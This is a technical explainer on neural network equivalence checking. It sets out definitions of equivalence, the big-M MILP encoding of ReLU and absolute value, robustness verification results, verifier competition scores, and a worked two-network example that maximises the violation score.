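# Checking neural network equivalence with mixed integer linear programs that find the largest violation

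## What it means for two neural networks to be equivalent

Equivalence checking for neural networks means proving that two trained networks behave alike on every input in a given set, or finding an input on which they differ. It is usually needed when an engineer makes a smaller or altered copy of a working network and wants to know whether the copy can replace the original. Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, proposed writing both networks as one mixed integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then searches for the input on which the two networks disagree most. There are several definitions of equivalence, and what counts as disagreement depends on which one is used.

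There are several ways to make a copy of a network. Pruning sets unimportant weights to zero, often with some retraining afterwards. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. In distillation, also called student-teacher training, a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Sometimes an engineer only retrains the network to cover new data or withstand attacks, so the copy is no smaller. Phones and embedded devices need small networks because they have little memory and energy. Small networks are also useful when time is short. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, checked pruned classifiers for particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a network in the first filtering stage would have to meet strict real-time limits.

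Equivalence checks can also guide compression, as they do for quantisation in *CEG4N* (2022). If a small network provably matches a large one, an engineer can verify other properties on the small one with less computation. Most compression methods come with no such proof. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that these methods rely on empirical evidence, usually accuracy on a test set.

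### The reference network and the test network

The original is the reference network R, and the copy is the test network T. Both receive the same input x, and both are feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through layers of neurons in one direction. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias) to get a sum s, and outputs ReLU(s) = max(0, s). The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is linear on each side of zero, so a network built from these neurons is piecewise linear. This means the input space divides into pieces, and every output is a linear function of the input on each piece.

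In a regression network, the last layer outputs the prediction itself, for example a steering angle. In a classifier, it outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_i) by the sum of all the exponentials. A linear program cannot express exponentials, but softmax never changes the order of the logits, so Kleine Büning and colleagues remove it after training and compare logits directly. Removing it does not affect questions about ranking, but it can affect questions about distance. For example, adding 10 to every logit moves every output by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

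### Equal, close, or ranked alike

Two networks R and T are exactly equivalent if R(x) = T(x) for every x in the input region. This is the right goal in some settings, such as that of *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), which concerns two implementations of the same model that ought to compute the same function. Exact equivalence almost never holds between separately trained networks. Training is partly random, so two runs with the same data and architecture end with different weights, and a single differing output on one input breaks equality.

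Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues tested 16 pairs of differing networks in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022). Some pairs classified bit strings, some classified handwritten digits, and three were versions of one steering controller after 30, 35 and 40 passes over its training data. The solver showed that none of the 16 pairs was exactly equivalent, taking at most 45 seconds per pair.

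To illustrate the weaker definitions, suppose that R outputs (3, 5, 2) on some input, so it ranks class 2 first, class 1 second and class 3 third.

| Property | Condition at every input in the region | T's output passes | T's output fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All outputs are identical | (3, 5, 2) | (3, 5, 2.001) |
| Epsilon, Chebyshev norm, ε = 0.25 | The largest single difference is at most ε | (3.2, 4.9, 2) | (3.3, 5, 2) |
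| Epsilon, Manhattan norm, ε = 0.25 | The differences add up to at most ε | (3.1, 4.9, 2) | (3.2, 4.9, 2) |
| Top-1 | R's highest class is also T's highest | (2, 9, 4) | (6, 5, 2) |
| Top-2 | R's highest class is among T's two highest | (6, 5, 2) | (6, 1, 2) |
| Top-2 ordering | R and T have the same first and second class, in that order | (1, 9, 0) | (2, 9, 4) |

Epsilon-equivalence suits regression, where the user cares about the size of the output. The Manhattan distance is never smaller than the Chebyshev distance, so the same ε is a stricter requirement under the Manhattan norm. Both norms fit into a MILP because they consist of absolute values, sums and maxima, which are piecewise linear. The Euclidean distance does not fit because it contains squares.

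Kleine Büning and colleagues, who use MILP, call top-1 equivalence "one-hot equivalence", while Eleftheriadis and colleagues, who use SMT, call it "argmax equivalence". For larger k, the two groups define different properties. Kleine Büning and colleagues' top-k equivalence allows T to pick a different class from R as long as R's choice is among T's k highest, so that T makes only sensible errors. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use the ordering property, which they call "top-k argsort equivalence" and which requires the first k places to match exactly. Raising k makes top-k equivalence easier to satisfy and the ordering property harder. Apart from how they treat ties, the two properties are the same only at k = 1.

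Epsilon-equivalence is not a mathematical equivalence relation, and neither is top-k equivalence for k above 1. An equivalence relation must be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. For example, if ε = 1 and three networks output 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on the same input, each neighbouring pair is within 1, but the first and last are 1.6 apart.

Top-2 equivalence requires the first network's top class to be among the second network's top two. This relation is neither transitive nor symmetric. Suppose networks A, B and C output (5, 4, 1), (4, 1, 5) and (1, 4, 5) on the same input. The relation holds from A to B because A's top class, class 1, comes second in B. It holds from B to C because B's top class, class 3, comes first in C. It does not hold from A to C, because class 1 comes last in C, or from B to A, because class 3 comes last in A.

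If an engineer prunes a network, quantises the result, and checks each new network only against the previous one, the final network may not be equivalent to the original. Under epsilon-equivalence, their outputs can differ by at most 2ε after two steps. Under top-2 equivalence, there is no similar bound on how far R's chosen class can fall in the final network's ranking. Top-1 equivalence and the ordering property are transitive, so for them checking each step is enough.

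Two networks with close outputs can also predict different classes. For example, if a two-class network R outputs (1.0, 0.9) and T outputs (0.9, 1.0), the Chebyshev distance is 0.1 and the Manhattan distance is 0.2. The pair passes with ε = 0.2 under either norm, but R picks class 1 and T picks class 2. Between R and T, the difference between the two logits can change by at most ε under the Manhattan norm and 2ε under the Chebyshev norm, so T must pick the same class as R if R's logits differ by more than that.

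Two networks can have outputs within a fixed distance of each other and still choose different classes. This happened with the smallest pair of bit-string classifiers that Eleftheriadis and colleagues tested, which were trained to recognise 10-bit strings with three or more consecutive ones. The solver took 35 seconds to prove that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 5 in the Manhattan norm, and 0.23 seconds to find an input on which they choose different classes. Conversely, (2, 9, 4) in the table has the same top class as R but is 7 away from it in the Manhattan norm.

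### Which inputs count

Every definition above applies to all inputs in a region, so the choice of region can decide whether two networks count as equivalent. Kleine Büning and colleagues worked with 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits, which gives 64 inputs, each between 0 and 16. When they allowed any values in that range, the solver found counterexamples to equivalence within a minute in every case. In one, the original network classifies the image as a 5 and a half-pruned copy classifies it as a 6. They call this counterexample "negligible in practice" because they don't consider the image a valid input. Such counterexamples can exist because training pushes two networks to agree near the training data, but they can still differ elsewhere.

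Their remedy was to group the training images into clusters and require equivalence only within a set distance of a cluster's centre. Other work uses a small box around a single test image, or fixes most pixels of an image and lets a few vary freely. A smaller region also makes the computation easier, because the solver can use tighter bounds on each neuron.

A proof over a tiny region, though, covers few of the inputs the network will receive in use, and a large region tends to contain a disagreement somewhere. In the 2024 paper, Teuber and colleagues think top-1 equivalence typically cannot be proved over large parts of the input space, because pruning always changes a network's behaviour. They propose requiring agreement only where R is confident.

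Running both networks on a large test set can't show that they are equivalent. Even if each of the 64 pixels could take only 17 whole-number values, there would be 17 to the power 64 possible images, about 10 to the power 79, and no test set covers a meaningful share of them. Test accuracy is an even weaker check because it compares each network with the labels, not with the other network. Two networks with equal accuracy can make their mistakes on different images.

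Two networks can have nearly the same test accuracy and still disagree on some inputs, as 2024 experiments by Teuber and colleagues show. They pruned and retrained classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and test accuracy fell by at most 0.09 percentage points. They then posed 2,400 top-1 queries about these copies, each over a small region around a reference image. The better of two versions of their tool proved equivalence in 1,433 cases, found a counterexample in 152 and could not decide the other 815.

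Sampling can also mislead the people who build the copy. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, studied networks that run on encrypted data. The encryption scheme supports addition and multiplication but not max(0, s), so designers replace each ReLU with a polynomial accurate only over a fixed range, which they usually estimate from sample inputs. On one network, Kern and colleagues could push values out of range and ruin the output for about 47% of the images they tried by altering the images slightly. Their alternative method computes ranges that provably cover every permitted input and certifies a bound on the output difference between the original network and its encrypted copy.

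### Counterexamples, proofs and solvers

A counterexample is an input in the region on which the property fails. It is easy to check by running both networks on it and comparing the outputs. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and its reliability depends on the method that produced it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the standard definitions that a verification algorithm is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true.

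Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce, and if the whole set satisfies the property, so does the network. If it does not, the set may just be too loose, so the verifier returns "don't know", as *FAME* (2026) describes. Some verifiers return a candidate counterexample anyway. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the candidate may be spurious, which can be checked by running the network on it.

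Exact methods such as MILP are complete, meaning that they always reach an answer if given enough time. Eleftheriadis and colleagues gave their solver ten minutes per query, and it could not determine for any of the three pairs of steering controllers whether the outputs stay within 0.5 of each other.

A MILP solver takes a list of variables, linear constraints on them, and a linear expression to maximise or minimise. It returns the best value and an assignment of the variables that achieves it, or reports that no assignment satisfies the constraints. A ReLU can be written in this format using a 0-1 variable that indicates which of its two linear pieces applies.

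A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either returns an assignment that makes it true ("satisfiable") or reports that none exists ("unsatisfiable"). SAT solvers can handle binarised networks, whose weights take only two values. In their 2018 survey, *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues found work on equivalence only for these networks. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also accepts arithmetic in the formula, so it can handle ordinary ReLU networks.

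To check equivalence with an SMT solver, one asks whether the region contains an input x on which R(x) and T(x) violate the property. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves equivalence, while "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of query to check explanations of circuits inside transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

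Three approaches to equivalence checking build on these tools. Kleine Büning and colleagues use a MILP solver to maximise a violation score over the region, which yields the size of the worst disagreement and the input that causes it. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use an SMT solver to decide a formula. The answer is yes or no, and a no comes with a counterexample that isn't necessarily the largest. Differential verification, the approach of *NeuroDiff* (2020), takes two networks, a box of inputs and an ε, and bounds the difference between the networks layer by layer. It was efficient for comparing a network with a copy whose weights were slightly rounded, but in 2021 Teuber and colleagues reported that it did not work at all for networks of different structure.

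## Why robustness verification is often written as a mixed integer program

Researchers first wrote ReLU networks as MILPs to answer questions about a single network. The best-known question is whether the network is robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network misclassifies. A network is robust around an input if no adversarial example exists within a set distance of that input.

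### Robustness as a maximisation problem

Let x0 be the original input, c its true class, and z_j(x) the logit for class j on input x. The input region contains every x whose entries each differ from those of x0 by at most a radius r and stay within the valid range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel. At each x, the quantity of interest is the margin by which the strongest wrong class beats the true one:

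v(x) = (largest z_j(x) over all j other than c) − z_c(x)

If the maximum of v over the region is negative, the network predicts class c throughout the region and is robust. If the maximum is positive, the input that achieves it is an adversarial example. For example, suppose class 2 is correct and the logits at x0 are (2.0, 5.0, 4.2), so v = 4.2 − 5.0 = −0.8. If another point in the region gives (2.1, 4.5, 4.9), then v = 4.9 − 4.5 = 0.4 at that point and the network is not robust.

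A verifier can also compute the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the distance from x0 to the nearest input that the network puts in a different class. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computes both this distance and the adversarial accuracy, which is the share of test inputs around which the network is robust at a given radius.

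Almost everything in these problems is linear. The weights are fixed after training, so each neuron's sum s is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear too. Two linear inequalities per input entry define the region, and the margin z_j − z_c is a difference of two variables. To minimise the Chebyshev distance, one adds a variable t, requires every entry to change by at most t, and minimises t. For the Manhattan distance, one adds such a variable for each entry and minimises their sum.

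Some conditions on probabilities can also be written as linear constraints. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider the condition that class i is at least α times as probable as class j. Both softmax probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels and leaves exp(z_i) ≥ α·exp(z_j). Taking logarithms gives z_i ≥ z_j + ln α, which is linear in the logits.

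That leaves the ReLU, which is where the 0-1 variables come in.

### The big-M encoding of a ReLU

Take one neuron with y = max(0, s), and suppose that s always lies between known bounds m and M over the region, with m < 0 < M. The encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four linear constraints. Substituting each value of a shows that they leave exactly the right y:

| Constraint | With a = 0 | With a = 1 |
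|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ s | y ≥ s | y ≥ s |
| y ≤ M·a | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ M |
| y ≤ s − m·(1 − a) | y ≤ s − m | y ≤ s |
| Together | y = 0 and s ≤ 0 | y = s and s ≥ 0 |

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second requires s ≤ 0. The fourth becomes s ≥ m, which always holds. With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal s, and the first requires s ≥ 0. The third becomes s ≤ M, which also always holds. At s = 0, either value of a is allowed and gives y = 0.

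The name "big-M" refers to the constants, which must be large enough for the unused constraint to have no effect. If M were smaller than a value that s can reach, the program would leave out some inputs, and the solver could miss an adversarial example among them. Constants that are too large never make the answer wrong, but they slow the search.

The maximum over wrong classes has a similar encoding, with one 0-1 variable per class and a constraint that exactly one is 1. A verifier can instead solve a separate MILP for each wrong class and take the largest result.

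### What happens when the 0-1 variable is relaxed

A network with 100 unstable neurons has up to 2^100 combinations of pieces, about 10^30, so no solver can try them all. MILP solvers use branch and bound, which starts by solving the linear relaxation, where each a may take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation's maximum margin is at least as large as the true one, so if it is negative, the network is robust and the search ends. Otherwise the solver picks a variable, creates one case with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and repeats the process on each.

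The speed of this search depends on how much the relaxation overestimates. For a fixed s, the two upper limits on y are M·a, which rises with a, and s − m·(1 − a), which falls with a because m is negative. The largest possible y is therefore where they meet, at a = (s − m)/(M − m), and this gives

y ≤ M·(s − m)/(M − m).

That is the straight line from (m, 0) to (M, M). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, it encloses a triangle with corners (m, 0), (0, 0) and (M, M), whose lower two sides are the ReLU. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar short proof. Many fast verifiers that use no MILP solver start from the same triangle.

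Loose bounds enlarge the triangle. With m = −2 and M = 3, the relaxation allows y up to 1.2 at s = 0, where the true value is 0. With m = −20 and M = 30, it allows y up to 12. The triangle's area is |m|·M/2, so it grows from 3 to 300.

If the bounds show that s is never positive, then y = 0. If they show that s is never negative, then y = s. In either case the neuron is stable, so it needs one linear equation and no 0-1 variable, and it adds no error to the relaxation.

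The triangle is the tightest convex shape around a ReLU if all one knows about s is its range. But s is computed from several inputs, and constraints on the individual inputs can give a tighter shape. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example s = x1 + x2 − 1.5 with both inputs between 0 and 1, so s ranges from m = −1.5 to M = 0.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.25. The inequality y ≤ 0.5·x2 holds for the true output at every input in this range, and it excludes the value 0.25 at that point.

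The gap between the triangle and the tightest convex shape can be arbitrarily large. Let s be the sum of ten inputs, each between −1 and 1. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, then s = 0 and the triangle allows y = 5, whereas the tightest convex shape allows only y = 0. With a few rounds of such inequalities added, Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, solved digit-classifier problems orders of magnitude faster.

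### Finding the bounds

The quickest way to get m and M is interval arithmetic. It multiplies both ends of each incoming value's range by the weight, then adds the smaller products and the bias to get the lower bound, and the larger products and the bias to get the upper bound. Applying max(0, ·) to both bounds gives the range of y, which is used in the same calculation for the next layer. For a box region, the bounds are exact on the first layer because the inputs vary independently. On later layers they can be loose, because neurons in the same layer depend on the same inputs.

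Suppose x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2. Both range from −2 to 2, so y1 and y2 range from 0 to 2. A neuron in the second layer computes s3 = y1 + y2 − 3.5. Interval arithmetic puts s3 between −3.5 and 0.5, which makes the neuron look unstable. But y1 = 2 requires x2 = 1, and y2 = 2 requires x2 = −1, so y1 and y2 can't both equal 2.

Linear programming gives tighter bounds. The solver maximises and then minimises s3, subject to the relaxed constraints of the earlier layers. The triangles give y1 ≤ (s1 + 2)/2 and y2 ≤ (s2 + 2)/2. Adding these gives y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so s3 is at most −0.5. The neuron is stable after all and needs no 0-1 variable. The true maximum is −1.5, but a tighter bound would not improve the encoding of this neuron.

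Tjeng and colleagues' verifier uses progressive tightening. It first computes interval bounds for each neuron and stops there if they show that the neuron is stable. It solves linear programs, which take longer, only for the remaining neurons.

### Early results with MILP

Cheng and colleagues used the encoding to measure a property of a whole classifier, its maximum resilience for a class. This is the largest perturbation size below which any input that the network assigns to the class with enough confidence is sure to keep that class among its k most probable. They measured perturbations in the Manhattan norm and used k = 2 in their experiments. Because the definition compares the network's outputs on two unknown inputs, the original and the perturbed one, it is closer to equivalence checking than robustness around one fixed image is.

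They used one constant M for both sides of each ReLU, so that s lies between −M and M, and chose M by interval arithmetic. With this and other improvements to the encoding, the solver ran about two orders of magnitude faster than with a plain encoding.

Tjeng and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2019, used separate bounds m and M and computed them for the small region around each image. Their verifier found minimum adversarial distortions for digit classifiers two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, an SMT solver built for ReLU networks. They took Reluplex's times from another group's paper, so some of the gap may come from different hardware, though probably not a factor of 100. They also found that, under the Chebyshev norm, the best distance guaranteed by fast incomplete verifiers was less than half the exact minimum distortion.

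One of their classifiers was a convolutional network for MNIST digits, trained to be robust. At radius 0.1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images and proved robustness for all the others. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network gets wrong unaltered. A strong gradient-based attack found examples for 4.11%, and the best earlier proof method gave an upper bound of 5.82%. Checking the full test set took about 10 hours on eight processors.

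They then removed one feature of the verifier at a time and repeated the test on this classifier. Build time is the time spent finding bounds, and a node is one case in the branch-and-bound search.

| Version | Mean build time (s) | Mean solve time (s) | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Linear programs for every bound, without intervals first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0% |
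| Bounds computed over all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| One symmetric constant instead of m and M | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

The third version also needed one initial build of 3,593 seconds, which the table leaves out. Progressive tightening cuts the time by only about half. The other two features matter far more because they determine the size of the triangles. For a neuron with s between −0.1 and 10, replacing those bounds with a symmetric constant of 10 makes the triangle 100 times larger. Tjeng and colleagues ran this test partly because none of the four earlier MILP verifiers had public code, so it compares against them only indirectly.

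They also checked a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs, and the solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of images. The network was far larger than any a complete verifier had handled before, but its size is a poor measure of how hard it was to check, because its designers had trained it to be easy to verify. It also misclassified 73% of unaltered test images.

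Verification time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number. Two of the MNIST networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. One had 121 unstable neurons per image on average and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with only 500 ReLUs, of which 298 were unstable, took 312 seconds on average, and the verifier left about 16% of its images undecided.

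### MILP solvers since then

Research groups now compare their verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. They then rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN won the last two rounds of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2025 it scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026 it scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400 and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks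 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5.

Both reports conclude that the best tools combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation replaces each unstable ReLU with one line above it and one line below it, and carries these through the layers until the output has a lower bound that is linear in the input. Minimizing a linear function over a box takes one pass of arithmetic, so no linear program is needed. The bound is looser than the one from the full triangle, which has two lower sides, but it takes much less computation.

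If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the region or restricts an unstable neuron to one piece of its activation function, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, and computes new bounds for each part. The calculation is the same for every part, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

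Some of these tools still use MILP solvers. On smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN computes tight bounds for the hidden neurons and then uses a MILP solver on the problem. Bright, which came seventh in 2026, can pass individual cases of its search to a MILP solver, and Vibecheck also includes MILP solving. MILP solvers can also generate cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) generates them inside branch and bound instead, because MILP solvers scale too poorly to produce them for large networks.

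Liao and colleagues argue that competition problems are mostly easy and that GPU-based search stalls on harder networks. They tested a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs that had no special training for verification. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness for 33% of images with a limit of 10 seconds per image, and for 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Attacks succeeded on 10%, so half the images remained undecided even at the longer limit. A full MILP also proved 40%, but it took about 6,100 seconds per image on average.

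A series of small MILPs worked better. Liao and colleagues run alpha-beta-CROWN briefly. For the images it leaves undecided, they then compute bounds neuron by neuron, using MILPs that keep 0-1 variables for only a few important ReLUs and relax the rest. The bounds remain valid because relaxing a variable only adds possibilities. Across six hard networks, this method left 8 to 15% of images undecided, compared with 20 to 58% for alpha-beta-CROWN with 2,000 seconds per image.

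The 2026 competition added its own harder problems, drawn from 60,000 robustness queries on six networks. The tool alpha-beta-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of those queries within 1,000 seconds each. Competition scores count only settled queries and give no extra credit for finding the largest violation, so they don't show which method is best at finding it.

### Replacing the label with a second network

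An equivalence query replaces the constant true class c of a robustness query with the output of the reference network R, which changes with the input x. For top-1 equivalence, the program must therefore encode which class R ranks first at each input, as well as whether the test network T ranks the same class first. It contains the constraints of both networks, which share the same input variables. The query doesn't require the correct label, so an engineer can pose it over any region, including one with no labelled image.

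If two robustness proofs show that networks R and T both choose class c throughout a region, then R and T are top-1 equivalent there. Equivalent networks need not be robust, however, because both can switch their prediction from 5 to 6 at exactly the same inputs.

Standard tools have only recently begun to accept such queries. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, could not express properties that involve several networks. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express them, and PyRAT's developers extended their tool to handle them.

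The second network also makes the search harder. If each network has 50 unstable neurons, the number of combinations rises from about 10¹⁵ for one network to about 10³⁰ for the pair. The relaxation ignores how similar the networks are. Suppose T is an exact copy of R, and some neuron has m = −2 and M = 3 in both. At s = 0, the relaxation allows y = 0 in one copy and y = 1.2 in the other, although the two values are always equal. The solver has to split cases to rule out this difference.

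## The case for maximising a violation score

Kleine Büning and colleagues chose to maximise the violation in their two-network program, rather than only check whether a counterexample exists, because the largest violation shows how far the two networks are from being equivalent. A satisfiability solver would return "a single and possibly very small violation".

Suppose an engineer accepts differences of up to 0.15 degrees between two steering networks. A solver that only decides whether the networks stay within this tolerance can stop at an input where the outputs differ by 0.1501, even if they differ by 15 somewhere else. The engineer then can't tell whether the networks nearly meet the tolerance or are far from it. Finding the largest difference distinguishes these cases, and it also answers the question for every other tolerance. If the largest difference is 0.2, the networks are epsilon-equivalent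 exactly when ε is at least 0.2. With a yes-or-no solver, the engineer would have to repeat the query with different values of ε to find that threshold.

### One program for two networks

The program is short when written with the networks as functions:

maximise d, subject to r = R(x), t = T(x) and d = f(r, t), with x in the input region.

Here r and t are the output lists of the networks R and T. The constraints r = R(x) and t = T(x) stand for the complete big-M encodings of the two networks. The function f computes the violation score d, and each equivalence property has its own f. Epsilon-equivalence holds if the maximum of d is at most ε, and exact and top-k equivalence hold if it is at most 0.

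Each network has its own neuron variables, but both use the same input variables. Otherwise, the solver could give R one image and T another, and almost any two networks would seem to disagree. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the same layout for a different purpose, comparing a classifier with a "hyper-network" whose weights are ranges instead of single numbers. Its program contains two copies of the neuron variables, and equations set the inputs of both copies equal to one shared x. The program adapts the robustness encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, but each sum in the hyper-network needs two inequalities instead of one equation because the weights are ranges.

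The program does not match neurons of R with neurons of T. The networks share only the input and the score, so they can differ in depth and width. Kleine Büning and colleagues compared a digit classifier that has hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons with copies of several shapes, including one with a single hidden layer of 36 neurons and one with three layers of 12.

Both networks must have the same number of outputs, and each output of R must mean the same as the output of T in the same position. Kleine Büning (2022) covers the method in the dissertation *Formal Verification of Industrial Software and Neural Networks*, and counts two networks as not equivalent if their numbers of inputs or outputs differ. When the formats differ, an engineer can add a layer that converts one into the other.

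The reference doesn't have to be a neural network, as long as it is piecewise linear. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) studies a ReLU network that approximates a piecewise-linear controller. Its mixed-integer programs compute the exact worst-case error between the two over a region, and how quickly that error can change with the input.

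### The score for epsilon-equivalence

For epsilon-equivalence, d is the distance between r and t. The Manhattan and Chebyshev distances are both computed from the absolute differences between matching outputs. Let e = r_j − t_j be the difference for output j, and let y = |e|.

A program that minimises an absolute value |e| needs only the constraints y ≥ e and y ≥ −e, because minimising y makes it equal to the larger of e and −e. Cheng and colleagues could use this encoding in their resilience program because they looked for the smallest perturbation. In *Tips and tricks*, a tutorial for the modelling language JuMP, Bhatia warns that the encoding fails when the program maximises. With e = 0.1, the constraints allow y = 0.1 but also y = 1,000,000, so a maximising solver would increase y without limit.

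The program therefore needs an upper limit on y as well, and linear constraints alone can't provide the right one. They always describe a convex set, which contains the whole line between any two of its points. The limit must allow y = 1 at e = −1 and at e = 1, but the midpoint of those two points is y = 1 at e = 0, where the limit must be 0. A 0-1 variable solves this by separating the two signs. If e lies between known bounds L < 0 and U > 0, and b is 0 or 1, the constraints are:

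| Constraint | With b = 0 | With b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ e | y ≥ e | y ≥ e |
| y ≥ −e | y ≥ −e | y ≥ −e |
| y ≤ e − 2L·(1 − b) | y ≤ e − 2L | y ≤ e |
| y ≤ −e + 2U·b | y ≤ −e | y ≤ −e + 2U |
| Together | y = −e and e ≤ 0 | y = e and e ≥ 0 |

If the bounds show that e never changes sign, then y is always e or always −e, and the program needs no 0-1 variable for that output.

The Manhattan distance d is the sum of the absolute differences y_j, and the Chebyshev distance d is the largest of them. Encoding the Chebyshev distance takes another 0-1 variable c_j per output. MOSEK's modelling guide chapter *Mixed integer optimization* gives a standard form, in which exactly one c_j equals 1 and every output has the constraints y_j ≤ d ≤ y_j + M·(1 − c_j) for a large enough constant M. The left-hand inequalities make d at least as large as every y_j, and the right-hand inequality for the output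 with c_j = 1 makes d no larger than that output's y_j.

The Chebyshev score can also be computed without these extra variables. For each output, one program maximises r_j − t_j and another maximises t_j − r_j. The largest result is the maximal violation. A network with ten outputs needs 20 programs, each with 0-1 variables only for the neurons. Splitting up the Manhattan score would take one program for each combination of signs, or 1,024 programs for ten outputs.

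The two-network MILP can also serve as a second step after a quicker check. *QEBVerif* (2022) compares a network with its quantised copy and first computes a range that contains every possible output difference. If the range lies between −ε and ε, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the method builds a MILP of both networks. It shrinks this program by analysing the bounds of each network separately and removing the 0-1 variables of stable neurons.

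There is no formula for choosing ε. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest that the user look at counterexamples one after another, decide whether each pair of outputs is close enough for the purpose, and set ε accordingly.

### A worked pair of networks

Take one input x between 0 and 2, and two small networks:

R(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1)

T(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x)

R has two hidden neurons and T has one. Both networks contain the neuron ReLU(x), whose sum is x. Since x is never negative in this region, the neuron is stable, and the program replaces ReLU(x) with x. The only unstable neuron is R's other one, whose sum s = x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1.

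Let y be the output of the unstable neuron and a its 0-1 variable. With m = −1 and M = 1, the big-M inequalities are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 1, y ≤ a and y ≤ x − a.

The last one comes from y ≤ (x − 1) + 1·(1 − a). Kleine Büning and colleagues write six inequalities per neuron, but the other two, s ≤ M·a and s ≥ m·(1 − a), follow from these four.

The outputs are r = x − 0.5y and t = 0.8x, so their difference is

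e = r − t = 0.2x − 0.5y.

The score d is the absolute value of e. Setting a to each of its values gives two cases that a person can solve by hand:

| Case | Inputs | Output of the neuron | Difference e | Range of e | Largest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | y = 0 | 0.2x | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2, at x = 1 |
| a = 1 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | y = x − 1 | 0.5 − 0.3x | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2, at x = 1 |

The maximal violation is 0.2, at x = 1, where R outputs 1 and T outputs 0.8. The pair is therefore epsilon-equivalent for ε = 0.25 but not for ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.15, every x strictly between 0.75 and about 1.17 is a counterexample. A solver that only decides whether the pair is equivalent may return any of them, such as x = 0.76, where the difference is 0.152.

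The sign of e that gives the largest violation isn't known in advance, so the program also contains the 0-1 variable b for the absolute value. The bounds on e affect how quickly the search ends. Interval arithmetic puts 0.2x between 0 and 0.4 and 0.5y between 0 and 0.5, so e lies between L = −0.5 and U = 0.4. When b may take any value from 0 to 1, d can rise to the line that joins d = 0.5 at e = −0.5 to d = 0.4 at e = 0.4. The relaxation then has a maximum of about 0.46 at x = 2, where the true score is only 0.1, and this maximum is too high to prove equivalence at ε = 0.25.

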